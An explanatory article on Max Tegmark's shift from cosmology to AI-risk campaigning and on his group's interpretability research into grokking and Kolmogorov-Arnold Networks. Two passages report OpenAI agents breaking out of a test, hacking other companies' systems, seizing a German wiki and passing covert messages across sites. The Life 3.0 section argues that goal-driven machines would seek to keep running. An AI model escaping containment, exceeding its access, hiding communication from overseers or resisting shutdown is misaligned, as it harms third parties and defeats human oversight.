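# Max Tegmark's move from cosmology to AI risk and physics-inspired interpretability

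## How did a cosmologist become an AI researcher and campaigner?

Max Tegmark is a Swedish-American physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He worked on cosmology and quantum information for about 25 years before turning his research group to machine learning, in which computers learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. He co-founded and chairs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and he wrote *Life 3.0* (2017), a popular book about where AI might lead. His group at MIT uses methods from physics to study how neural networks, the programs behind nearly all current AI, work internally.

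As a cosmologist, Tegmark developed statistical methods for working out the properties of the universe from galaxy surveys and maps of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang. The public knew him better for the mathematical universe hypothesis, his 2007 proposal that the physical world is a mathematical structure. The mathematician Edward Frenkel dismissed it as "science fiction and mysticism". Tegmark's MIT faculty biography now gives his main focus as the "physics of intelligence", though he still takes part in HERA, a radio astronomy collaboration.

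### The institute came before the laboratory

Tegmark was already campaigning at high school in Stockholm, where he volunteered for a peace society that worked for nuclear disarmament. In the spring of 2014 he founded the Future of Life Institute with the physicist Anthony Aguirre, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, the AI researcher Viktoriya Krakovna and his wife, Meia Chita-Tegmark. Tegmark (2014), in *FLI launch event @ MIT*, dated the public launch to May 24, when the actor Alan Alda moderated a panel in an MIT auditorium. Topics that evening included AI, synthetic biology and personal genetics.

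Tegmark's laboratory followed about two years later. In *Max Tegmark*, a January 2021 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that almost five years had passed since he shifted his MIT research from physics to machine learning, which puts the change in early 2016. By his own account, given after things had gone well, his colleagues were polite but wondered whether he had lost his mind. He said that he and a few others slowly persuaded more of the physics department to take an interest. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) then gave MIT and several neighboring universities $20 million over five years for a center on AI and fundamental physics. After that, he said, the colleagues who had looked at him oddly stopped asking what the point was.

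Tegmark was already worried about AI when he began researching it, and he seems to have picked a research program that suited the worry. That is a good way to choose a problem, but it means that his early authority on AI risk rested on argument and on his standing as a physicist, since he had not yet done the research on AI systems that he became known for.

Few researchers could have changed fields so freely. Tegmark had won tenure at the University of Pennsylvania in 2003 and was a senior professor at MIT by 2016, so he could not lose his job because the change puzzled his colleagues, and he could spend several years on unfamiliar work before it led to a center. Donors paid for the institute, which gave him a staff and a platform outside the university. Students did much of the technical work. Ziming Liu, then a doctoral student in the group, is the first author of its best-known papers,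 on grokking, a form of delayed learning (2022), and on the Kolmogorov-Arnold Network, a new type of neural network (2024).

### The argument of *Life 3.0*

*Life 3.0* sorts living things by how much of themselves they can redesign. A bacterium is Life 1.0 because evolution sets both its body and its behavior. Humans are Life 2.0 because evolution still sets their bodies, which Tegmark calls hardware, but they can rewrite much of their software by learning a language or a trade. Life 3.0 could redesign its hardware as well. Nothing on Earth fully does this yet, and Tegmark thinks advanced AI may be the first to do so.

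Tegmark argues that superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks, is possible. He defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish complex goals, and argues that it does not depend on the material that carries it out. He compares computation to waves. A physicist can use an equation to work out how a wave spreads and reflects without knowing whether it travels through water or air. Similarly, the same calculation can run on transistors or neurons, provided that the parts interact in the right pattern. If thinking is a kind of computation, then no known law of physics restricts it to brains or limits it to the human level. A reader may doubt that premise, and the argument does not predict when superintelligence might arrive.

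The last part of the argument is that a very capable machine is dangerous if its goal conflicts with human needs, even if it hates no one. Tegmark thinks people should worry about this rather than about the machines in films that turn evil or become conscious and resent their makers. A machine can have a goal without having feelings, as a heat-seeking missile does. Almost any goal also gives a machine reason to keep itself running and to gather resources, because both help it succeed.

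He was still arguing this way in October 2026, when he told the physicist Brian Keating in an interview to think of superintelligent AI as a new species, according to the Ukrainian outlet InternetUA's *Надрозумний ШІ може стати новим видом, який витіснить людей* (2026). People keep horses because they find them useful or like them, he said, and destroy ants that get in the way. He said that if superintelligent robots decided to cover California with data centers, residents who tried to save their houses would be like the ants.

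The book lays out twelve possible futures without predicting which will come. They include an egalitarian utopia, a world in which AI keeps a few humans as zoo animals, and extinction, and Tegmark asks readers which they would want. The reviewer for *Publishers Weekly* liked the book but pointed out that Tegmark calls for research on how to keep control of superintelligent machines while conceding that controlling them may be almost impossible. The objection is serious, because if control is nearly hopeless, research is a weak remedy, and the more natural conclusion is that nobody should build the machines. Tegmark's institute has since moved a long way toward that conclusion.

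### From conferences to a proposed ban

In its first years the institute worked with the AI industry. In January 2015 it brought AI developers together with economists, lawyers and ethicists in Puerto Rico. Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and many AI researchers signed an open letter from the meeting on research to keep AI safe and beneficial. Musk gave 10 million dollars, and the institute awarded about 7 million to 37 projects in a first round of grants. The Future of Life Institute's *Our history* describes this as the first peer-reviewed grant program for AI safety. A second conference, at Asilomar in California in January 2017, produced the Asilomar AI Principles, a set of guidelines for developing AI responsibly. Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, two founders of modern machine learning, signed them, and the California legislature endorsed them in 2018.

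In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, gave the institute cryptocurrency worth about $665 million, some 66 times Musk's gift. The institute started a $25 million grant program that year. The money probably also made it easier for the institute to fall out with the companies it had once invited to its conferences.

In March 2023, a couple of weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked developers to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a way that outsiders could verify, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if they refused. Bengio, Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed. Some signatories feared for human survival, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who also signed, was more concerned about AI-generated propaganda. Musk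 predicted that the leading developers would ignore the letter, and no major developer paused.

The letter did get Tegmark an audience in Washington. In October 2023 he was one of 23 experts at a Senate forum on AI. He said there that lawmakers were too slow in dealing with existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival, according to the Washington Examiner's *Organizer of AI ‘pause’ letter warns Congress is not moving fast enough*. Tegmark (2023) gave the senators five policy recommendations in *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum*.

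In October 2025 the institute went from calling for a pause to calling for a ban. Its Statement on Superintelligence called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The signatories included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, the former national security adviser Susan Rice, the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. In a poll released with the statement, 64% of Americans favored waiting until superintelligence is provably safe and controllable, and 5% favored the fastest possible development. The exact figures deserve some caution because the institute published the poll together with its own campaign text.

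In March 2026 it followed with the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which repeated the ban and added safety tests before release and, in some cases, criminal liability for executives. AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) counted 34 principles, and NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026) counted 33. Tegmark told AFP that AI offers "incredible opportunities" but that companies are in a "race to replace" people.

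### Tegmark's campaign in autumn 2026

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents, programs that pursue a task over many steps on their own, had broken out of a test and hacked other companies' systems. Tegmark called this a "canary in the coal mine" on Democracy Now! Senator Bernie Sanders, who had introduced a bill to pause AI development, arranged a private briefing for senators on September 16. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, listed the speakers as Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had helped investigate the incident. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, noted that nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was on the schedule, so the senators were to hear one side of the argument.

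The day before, the institute had held a Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, where Sanders and Bannon were among the speakers. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren came out for a pause on advanced AI the day after the assembly. Tegmark told Cirrone (2026), in *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*, that lawmakers were taking the risks more seriously and that he wanted an "FDA for AI". The FDA, the US drug regulator, must approve a new drug before a company may sell it, so the comparison implies that AI developers would have to show their systems are safe.

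In November he signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, an attack on the AI company Anthropic ahead of its sale of shares to the public. The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to be first to achieve recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build or improve their own successors, while warning that such systems could escape human control. Tegmark went further in the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), calling the company "the most guilty" of its kind and accusing it of wearing "two faces". The release is a campaign text and argues only one side. Anthropic has long argued that powerful AI is coming anyway and that it is better for developers who care about safety to be at the front. Tegmark's answer would be a law that binds all developers, and Aguirre, now the institute's president and chief executive,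 asked Anthropic in the same release to push for one.

Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, pointed out that the signatories include Guillaume Verdon, who, as "Beff Jezos", is a leading voice of a movement for faster AI development. He and Tegmark can agree that Anthropic should not gain power, but on very little else. As with the pause letter, a signature shows support for the text, not necessarily for Tegmark's view of the risk.

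### Objections to the campaign

Some of the sharpest criticism of the pause letter came from researchers whose work it cited. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell had co-written *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper on the harms of large language models. Mitchell said the letter took questionable ideas for granted and set priorities that suited the institute's supporters. She also said that ignoring the harms AI was already doing was a privilege some people did not have.

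The institute's work since then makes it hard to argue that it ignores present harms. In October 2023, it and the youth network Encode Justice called in a letter for three US policies against both present and future harms. In 2024 it started a campaign to ban deepfakes with partners including the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and in 2026 it agreed to help Florida collect reports of harm from AI companion apps. Mitchell's point about who sets the priorities is harder to answer, because the ban on superintelligence is still one of the institute's central demands.

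Some evidence suggests that attention now flows the other way. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans working on AI safety, in which the public ranked existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, below job losses and damage to human relationships. The coalition of unions, churches and politicians from both ends of the spectrum formed around other concerns as well as superintelligence, and the campaign seems to draw much of its strength from anger about AI's present dangers.

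Other critics think the danger is exaggerated. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported the view that "doomerism" is another form of hype for the AI industry, since a product that might end the world must be very powerful. O'Sullivan's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025) criticizes technology leaders who present godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. That criticism applies less to Tegmark than to company executives, because he denies that superintelligence is inevitable and wants to ban it. But he agrees with them that companies could build it soon, so the dispute depends on evidence about what the systems can do.

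Events in 2026 made Tegmark's worry about loss of control difficult to dismiss as science fiction. Stan described how OpenAI's agents coordinated a breakout to reach Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and then took over a German wiki for two months. Six research groups found that the agents had used at least ten more sites to pass messages. The incident does not settle whether loss of control would lead to human extinction. That claim still rests on an argument, much the same one that Tegmark made in 2017.

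In January 2023 the Swedish magazine *Expo* reported that the institute had offered $100,000 to a foundation set up by *Nya Dagbladet*, a far-right online newspaper for which Tegmark's brother had written. Tegmark replied that the institute had rejected the grant because of what its own checks uncovered, long before the press took an interest. He said the institute finds Nazi and pro-Nazi groups despicable and would never knowingly support them.

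### Neural networks and "intelligible intelligence"

Tegmark's laboratory works on a narrower problem than his institute does. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A list of numbers goes in, the network multiplies and adds them in a fixed sequence, and other numbers come out. In the standard simple type, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), weighted sums alternate with a fixed nonlinear function σ. With one intermediate layer, an input x gives the output

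f(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

where the tables of numbers W₁ and W₂ and the lists b₁ and b₂ hold the weights. Without σ the whole expression would collapse into a single weighted sum, and the network could learn only straight-line relationships.

Training means adjusting the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. Suppose the task is to predict where a thrown ball will land from its speed and angle, and a researcher has recorded 100 throws. The computer measures how far the network's predictions are from the recorded landings, for instance by the average squared error E. It then changes each weight w a little in the direction that reduces the error:

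w → w − η ∂E/∂w

Here ∂E/∂w is the rate at which the error changes with that weight, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Training repeats this many thousands of times. It works because a small change in a weight makes only a small change in the output, so the computer can tell whether it is getting closer to the right output. Tegmark contrasts this with changing random letters in an ordinary computer program, which usually breaks it. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, he argued that the networks' power comes from this smoothness, and called the idea that it comes from their mystery "total nonsense".

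A network can fit the examples well without learning the rule, because with enough weights it could store all 100 landings. Researchers therefore train it on perhaps 80 throws and test it on the other 20. Generalization is correct performance on examples not used in training. A network that fits the training examples but fails on new ones is overfitting.

A good test score shows how the network behaves on throws like those in the test, but it is little guide to how the network would handle a throw in a storm. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out the algorithms a trained network uses from its internal workings, so that people could predict what it would do. This is difficult because someone can read millions of a network's weights and still learn almost nothing about how it works.

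Tegmark calls the goal "intelligible intelligence", meaning AI that people can trust because they understand it. In the same interview, he said the worst failures of automation so far came from people trusting systems they understood less well than they thought. He cited the Boeing 737 Max and a trading firm whose new software lost about $10 million a minute for 44 minutes. Both examples support his point about misplaced trust, but neither involved an opaque neural network, so they don't show that anyone can make a large one intelligible.

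Tegmark explains his optimism with a story about Galileo. As a boy, Galileo could presumably catch an apple because his brain had learned to predict its path. As an adult, he wrote down the formula for that path, a parabola, which was simpler and more accurate than what his brain had been doing. Tegmark wants to do the same with machines by first training a network that works, then using other methods to turn it into something a person can read, as his group's program AI Feynman did with formulas from physics textbooks. For safety-critical systems, he also hopes for a proof that they will always do what people expect. The plan assumes that the network contains a short rule, like the one for a thrown apple. A network trained on most of the internet may not, and Tegmark's group began with small problems whose rules it already knew.

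## What did the grokking papers explain, and has the explanation held up?

One of those small problems came from OpenAI. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to fill in gaps in arithmetic tables. The arithmetic was modular, meaning that numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. In the best-known run, the network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. It received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no indication that 5 comes after 4.

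The network fitted its training examples almost perfectly in fewer than 1,000 steps. On the other half of the table, it did hardly better than guessing until about step 100,000, so up to then it looked like ordinary overfitting. It took nearly a million steps to get almost all of that half right. Power and colleagues gave the name grokking to generalization that comes long after a network has fitted its training examples.

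Smaller training sets made the delay much longer. In one task, when the network had about 25 to 30% of the table, removing another 1% of the data raised the median time to generalize by 40 to 50%. Weight decay, a training rule that steadily shrinks the weights, let a network generalize from less than half the data it needed with most other methods. But Power and colleagues left weight decay out of the best-known run to show how late generalization can begin, and that choice has complicated later explanations.

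### The effective theory

Tegmark's group took up the puzzle within months. In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) built a toy model, a system simple and small enough to analyze fully. Their network adds ordinary whole numbers. It represents each one by an embedding, a list of adjustable numbers that one can picture as a point on a sheet of paper. To compute 6 + 8, it adds the embeddings E₆ and E₈ and passes the result to a decoder, an MLP that must turn it into the answer.

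Suppose the network trains on 6 + 8, and the decoder learns to output 14 for the point E₆ + E₈. If E₅ + E₉ is the same point, the decoder will also output 14 for 5 + 9, even though the network never trained on that sum. Four embeddings related in this way form the corners of a parallelogram.

Other training examples can force E₅ + E₉ to equal E₆ + E₈. The sums 5 + 8 and 6 + 7 have the same answer. If the decoder gives different outputs at different points, it can fit both only if E₅ + E₈ = E₆ + E₇. For the same reason, 7 + 9 and 8 + 8 require E₇ + E₉ = E₈ + E₈. Adding the two equations and canceling the shared terms leaves E₅ + E₉ = E₆ + E₈. Enough constraints like these force the embeddings to lie evenly spaced along a straight line, and the network can then add any pair.

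To predict how this happens, Liu and colleagues used an effective theory, which in physics is a simple description that keeps only the quantities that matter at the chosen scale. They dropped the decoder and treated the embeddings as particles that pull each other into parallelograms. The embeddings move so as to reduce an effective loss ("loss" is the usual word for the error that training reduces):

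ℓ = (1/NZ) Σ |Eᵢ + Eⱼ − Eₘ − Eₙ|²

The sum runs over the N parallelograms that the training pairs imply. Z is the sum of the embeddings' squared lengths, so the loss does not fall just because every embedding shrinks.

The theory predicts how much data the network needs. The numbers from 0 to 9 form 55 different pairs, and if the training set includes too few of them, its equations allow the embeddings to settle in arrangements other than a line. The calculation put the threshold at about 40% of the pairs, or 22 of them, and real networks changed sharply at about the same fraction. This match is the best result in the paper, though the setting was favorable. The researchers had built the addition of embeddings into the network, so it did not have to learn that step.

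The theory also predicts how long the network takes to generalize. Near its minimum, the effective loss is shaped like a bowl in many dimensions, and the eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, λ₃ and so on, in increasing order, measure how steep the bowl is in each direction. A deviation in direction i shrinks as e^(−λᵢt). The first two eigenvalues are always zero, because shifting or stretching the whole line leaves it a line. If λ₃ is also zero, the line can bend in some way without raising the effective loss, and that bend never straightens out, so the network does not generalize. Otherwise, λ₃ is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue, and the slowest deviation shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 every 1/(ηλ₃) steps, where η is the step size, or learning rate. Larger training sets have a larger λ₃ on average, which explains why more data shortens the delay.

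Here Liu and colleagues found only qualitative agreement between theory and experiment. The predicted paths of the embeddings resembled those in trained networks, and the predicted and measured times both fell as data increased, but the times themselves differed. The researchers suggested that this might be because the theory left out the decoder and used an effective loss that differed from the real one.

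They then varied the decoder's learning rate and weight decay and sorted the results into four phases, as a physicist would map where water is ice, liquid or steam. In "comprehension", the network reaches 90% accuracy on both training and held-out examples within 100,000 steps, with a gap of less than 1,000 steps between the two. In "grokking", the gap is longer. In "memorization", only the training accuracy reaches 90%, and in "confusion", neither does. Grokking lay between comprehension and memorization, and the researchers interpreted it as a sign of badly chosen training settings. In a transformer trained on addition modulo 53, they removed the delay with heavy dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. The comparison with physics is loose because the researchers chose the cutoffs between phases, while the freezing point of water is a physical property.

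### *Omnigrok* and the delay formula

The effective theory described which embeddings allow a network to add. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) looked for a cause of the delay that could apply to any task. The paper came out in October and appeared the next year at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference.

Omnigrok's explanation depends on the weight norm, the overall size of a network's weights (the square root of the sum of their squares). For each norm w, the researchers looked for the weights with the lowest training loss and measured their test loss. Plotted against w, the training loss is L-shaped. It is high when the weights are too small to fit the examples and near zero for all larger norms. The test loss is U-shaped, with its lowest point near some norm w_c.

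A network that starts with a norm w₀ well above w_c soon finds weights that fit the training examples. The training loss is flat there, so it gives the weights almost no push in any direction. Weight decay still shrinks them, at a rate proportional to their size:

dw/dt = −γw, so w(t) = w₀e^(−γt)

where γ is the strength of the decay. The network generalizes when w(t) reaches w_c. Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives the delay:

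t ≈ ln(w₀/w_c)/γ

If the weights start at twice the ideal norm, the delay is ln 2, or about 0.69, divided by γ. That is 0.69 units of time with γ = 1 and 23.1 with γ = 0.03, about 33 times as long. At a learning rate of 0.0003, if each step shrinks the weights by a fraction equal to the learning rate times γ, the delays are about 2,300 and 77,000 steps.

Liu and colleagues tested the formula with a "teacher" network that had random weights and a "student" of the same design that learned to copy it from 100 examples. When they doubled the student's initial weights, it never generalized without weight decay. It generalized late with a weight decay of γ = 0.03 and sooner with γ = 1. For values of γ in between, the time to fit the training examples stayed the same, while the time to generalize was inversely proportional to γ, as the formula predicts. A student whose initial weights were half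 the usual size generalized quickly in every case.

"Omnigrok" reports grokking in three tasks where it would not normally be expected. A network trained on only 1,000 images from MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits, started with enlarged weights, and its test accuracy rose long after it had fitted the images. With 1,000 film reviews from IMDb and initial weights six times the usual size, the network fitted the reviews within 100 steps and began to generalize at around 1,000, though less suddenly. With 200 molecules from the QM9 chemistry database and tripled initial weights, the test loss dropped sharply after about 10,000 steps.

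These conditions were unusual, and Liu and colleagues themselves called the enlarged weights "a bit artificial". On the reviews and the molecules, networks with ordinary initial weights did not grok, and with large datasets the training and test losses had similar shapes, so the mechanism could not work. The experiments therefore show that grokking is possible outside arithmetic, but they give no reason to think it is common. The molecule experiment also used no weight decay, so the formula alone would predict an infinite delay. The paper attributes the result to implicit regularization, meaning some other part of training that favors simpler solutions, but does not identify that part.

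In arithmetic, networks grok even when their starting weights are not enlarged. According to the paper, memorizing a table with poor embeddings takes large weights, while a network with good embeddings needs much smaller ones, so a normal starting norm is too large for the solution the network eventually finds. In a transformer learning addition modulo 113, the norm did rise during memorization and then fall as the network generalized. When the researchers held the norm at 80% of its usual starting value, the delay almost disappeared. This is better evidence than the norm's rise and fall because the researchers changed the suspected cause directly.

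The inverse relation with γ held over about two orders of magnitude in that transformer. On MNIST it held only for γ between roughly 0.1 and 1. Below that range, the network generalized sooner than the formula predicts.

### What the network learns during the delay

A network's weight norm is a single number, so it isn't enough to identify the algorithm the network has learned. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the table for addition modulo 113 and worked out the algorithm it used to get its answers.

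The network places each number on a circle, as on a clock face with 113 hours, and adds two numbers by adding their angles. For each possible answer c it then computes a score of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

which is highest when c is the right answer. The network used five values of k, which amount to five clocks whose hands turn at different speeds. Wrong answers can score well on one clock, but only the right answer has the top score on all five. The five terms accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's outputs. When the researchers deleted any one of them, the loss rose significantly. When they deleted everything except the five, it fell by 70%, so the leftover parts had been getting in the way.

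Because Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could follow it through training. For about the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorized. From then until about pass 9,400, it built the clock algorithm while accuracy on held-out pairs stayed low. Weight decay then removed the memorized answers, and accuracy jumped. The jump therefore came at the end of a gradual change, but the researchers could not predict when it would happen.

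This account and *Omnigrok* are partly compatible. Both rely on weight decay, and in the experiments by Nanda and colleagues the weight norm fell while the algorithm formed, then fell faster during the cleanup. But they explain the delay before generalization differently. In *Omnigrok*, the delay is the time the weights take to become small enough, while in the other account the network spends most of it building the algorithm. The second account is more informative about what a network will do. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later supported it with an analysis of two-layer networks, in which weight decay removes the frequencies that the network does not need.

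Nanda and colleagues found grokking in their setup only when they used weight decay or some other form of regularization. The best-known run by Power and colleagues grokked without weight decay, but it lasted up to a million steps, compared with 40,000 in Nanda and colleagues' setup, which may explain part of the difference.

*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), by Zhong, Liu, Tegmark and colleagues, found that some similar networks, trained on addition modulo 59, used a different method from the clock. The clock method adds angles, which requires multiplication. A transformer can multiply using attention, the mechanism that lets it weigh its inputs against each other. When the researchers switched attention off, the network took the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle and checked which slice of the disk it fell in, as if the disk were a pizza.

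With a single circle, the pizza method can't distinguish between pairs of opposite numbers. On a 12-hour clock, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have different answers, 8 and 10, but both pairs have their midpoint at the center. A pizza network compensates by using several circles. The researchers' example network got 32.8% of the sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three. When they isolated a single circle, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its outputs, compared with about 75% for the clock formula.

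As the researchers increased the strength of attention from zero, networks switched from the pizza method to the clock method, with wider networks switching at higher strengths. All of these networks reached perfect accuracy on held-out sums, so the researchers could not have distinguished the two methods by test score. Many networks used neither method. Only about 34% of the one-layer networks in the study had embeddings that formed clean circles, compared with 6 to 12% of deeper ones. Researchers who study one network carefully may therefore learn little about another with slightly different settings.

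In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues replied that clock and pizza are two versions of one method. They compared this method to the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about finding a number from its remainders. For example, the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. Similarly, each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and only the right answer is in every set. The sets are approximate, so a network can use them even when the modulus is prime. Under their theory, the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and their experiments supported this.

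Both papers can be right, because the networks share a general strategy but differ in their individual calculations. The useful level of description depends on what someone wants to predict. For example, only the detailed description shows that the pizza algorithm has trouble with opposite numbers.

### Is the weight norm the cause?

Later work showed that grokking doesn't require clock-like representations or neural networks. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression, which fits a weighted sum to data, and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting curves. They suggested that it may occur in any model that searches for a solution by balancing error against complexity. This idea is similar to that of *Omnigrok*, but it suggests that learning embeddings is only one of several ways grokking can arise.

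*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026) describes several other results that conflict with the weight-norm explanation. Golechha reported in 2024 that networks grokked on MNIST and IMDb without weight decay while their norm was rising, and concluded that the norm is correlated with grokking but does not cause it. In 2025 Notsawo and colleagues produced grokking by rewarding other kinds of simplicity, such as having many weights equal to zero, and the norm often grew as the network generalized. Singh and colleagues also produced grokking with a rising norm and no weight decay. The strict form of the *Omnigrok* explanation, that a network generalizes because its norm has fallen to w_c, cannot account for these cases.

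In June 2026 Truong and colleagues tested the cause directly. They first trained a small MLP on modular addition without constraining its weight norm, and found that it grokked at nearly the same norm, the critical norm, in every run. They then trained identical copies, rescaling all the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple of that value. The *Omnigrok* formula implies that a network held at 1.3 times the critical norm should never generalize, because its norm never falls to the critical value.

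The networks did generalize, but those with larger norms took longer. The median network took 1,492 steps at 0.85 times the critical norm, 4,077 at the critical norm, 13,426 at 1.15 times, and 27,925 at 1.3 times. Over most of this range, each extra 10% of norm roughly doubled the delay. An eightfold change in the learning rate had much less effect, typically changing the delay by a factor of two or three. If the experiment had stopped at 20,000 steps, the networks with the largest norm would have seemed unable to generalize.

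*Omnigrok* was right that the weight norm sets the delay in these networks, but wrong that the critical norm, w_c, is a threshold. Truong and colleagues point out that the networks they held below w_c behaved just like networks with stronger weight decay, so only the delay above w_c is clearly an effect of the norm separate from that of weight decay.

The effect also depends on the design of the network. Transformers usually contain normalization layers, which rescale the signals passing through them, so making the earlier weights larger has little effect on the output. In a one-layer transformer with normalization, fixing the norm of any one group of weights changed the delay only slightly. Without normalization, the delay law returned and was about twice as steep. Only part of the result carried over to a second task, in which the network has to find the few inputs that determine the answer.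 The networks were small and a single research group ran the experiments, but a controlled intervention is stronger evidence than the earlier correlations.

### The spectral theory of September 2026

The most recent account gives weight decay a more active part. Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, start from the fact that weight decay keeps pulling a network's outputs away from their targets, so a small error remains even when every training answer is correct. They split this error into independent patterns. Each pattern has a strength Λ, which measures how easily the network can change its output in that pattern by adjusting its weights. In a network with one hidden layer, the share of a pattern that remains as error is

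2λ/(Λ + 2λ)

where λ is the weight decay in suitable units. With λ = 0.01, a strong pattern with Λ = 10 keeps an error of 0.2%, while a weak one with Λ = 0.02 keeps 50%.

Training on this leftover error strengthens the weak patterns that the task requires, which in modular addition are the same waves that Nanda and colleagues found. Many held-out answers may become correct when the patterns reach about the same strength, so a smooth change inside the network can produce a sudden jump in accuracy. With too much weight decay, the patterns never grow strong enough for the network to generalize.

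The theory predicts a delay proportional to 1/(ηλ), the same dependence on weight decay as in *Omnigrok*. Pracher and colleagues checked this on a grid of 7,560 settings for an MLP and 1,890 for a transformer, and the scaling held in both. They also predicted curves marking where in the grid networks would grok, but they fitted the constants in those curves to the boundaries they observed, so the match supports the shape of the curves but not their position.

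Pracher and colleagues acknowledge that the timing cannot establish the mechanism. Linear models with fixed features, which build no new representation, show the same inverse relation between delay and weight decay. That relation was one of the main pieces of evidence for *Omnigrok*, so the original case for it is weaker now that several different mechanisms are known to produce the same result. Pracher and colleagues therefore also measured the patterns directly and saw them sharpen after the training examples were fitted, which could not happen in a model with fixed features.

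Their derivation assumes a squared-error loss, training on all the data at once and a network without normalization layers, and it follows one pattern at a time. It also needs weight decay to create the leftover error, so it does not explain the original grokking run by Power and colleagues, which used no weight decay. Thilak and colleagues proposed one possible explanation for that run in 2022, that an instability in the training method may act as a hidden form of regularization.

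## Are Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks more accurate and easier to interpret than ordinary networks?

Before Tegmark's group worked on grokking, it wrote a program for symbolic regression, the search for a readable formula that fits a table of data. Johannes Kepler did this by hand in the early 1600s, and it took him four years and about 40 failed attempts to find that the orbit of Mars is an ellipse. A computer cannot try every formula, because the number of candidates grows exponentially with their length.

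### How AI Feynman finds a formula

The program by Udrescu and Tegmark (2019), in *AI Feynman*, makes the problem smaller before it searches. One of their test cases was Newton's law of gravity, which gives the force between two masses at different positions:

F = Gm₁m₂ / [(x₂ − x₁)² + (y₂ − y₁)² + (z₂ − z₁)²]

The program starts with only a table that has nine columns of inputs and one for the force. Both sides of a physical equation must have the same units, so it can combine the nine inputs into six ratios, such as a = m₂/m₁. In terms of these ratios, the unknown formula is

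a / [(b − 1)² + (c − d)² + (p − q)²]

The program then trains an MLP to predict the output, which lets it estimate values that are missing from the table. To look for symmetry, it adds the same amount to c and d and checks whether the MLP's output changes. The output stays the same, so only the difference c − d matters, and one column can replace two. The same goes for p and q. To look for separability, the program checks whether the function is a product of two parts with no variables in common. A function f(x, y) passes this test if, for fixed values x₀ and y₀,

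f(x, y) f(x₀, y₀) = f(x, y₀) f(x₀, y)

Here the variable a separates from everything else, so the program splits the table into two smaller problems and starts again on each. It can solve both by fitting a polynomial, one of them after taking its reciprocal. For harder pieces, the program tries short formulas one by one.

AI Feynman recovered all 100 formulas that Udrescu and Tegmark took from *The Feynman Lectures on Physics*, while the commercial program Eureqa recovered 71. But they had tuned AI Feynman on those 100, so a fairer test is the set of 20 harder physics formulas they chose afterward. AI Feynman solved 90% of these and Eureqa 15%. The gap was much smaller on another published set, made up mostly of arbitrary combinations of functions, where AI Feynman solved 66.7% and Eureqa 48.9%. AI Feynman works best on formulas with the symmetries that are common in physics.

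The original program also needed fairly clean data. *AI Feynman 2.0* (Udrescu, Tan and colleagues, 2020) is typically orders of magnitude more robust to noise. It searches for the most accurate formula at each level of complexity, so a user can choose a simpler one that fits slightly less well.

In both versions the MLP stays unreadable, and the program uses it only to get information about the data. Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks (KANs) are a second way to get a formula from a network. A person reads the formula off the trained KAN.

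### An old theorem and a new network

In the 1950s the mathematicians Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold proved that addition is, in a sense, the only operation on several variables that anyone needs. Any continuous function of n variables on a bounded region has the form

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ_q Φ_q( Σ_p φ_qp(x_p) )

where p runs from 1 to n, q runs from 1 to 2n + 1, and every Φ and φ is a function of one variable. Multiplication is a simple example, because xy = ½(x + y)² − ½(x² + y²), which uses only squares, sums and constant factors.

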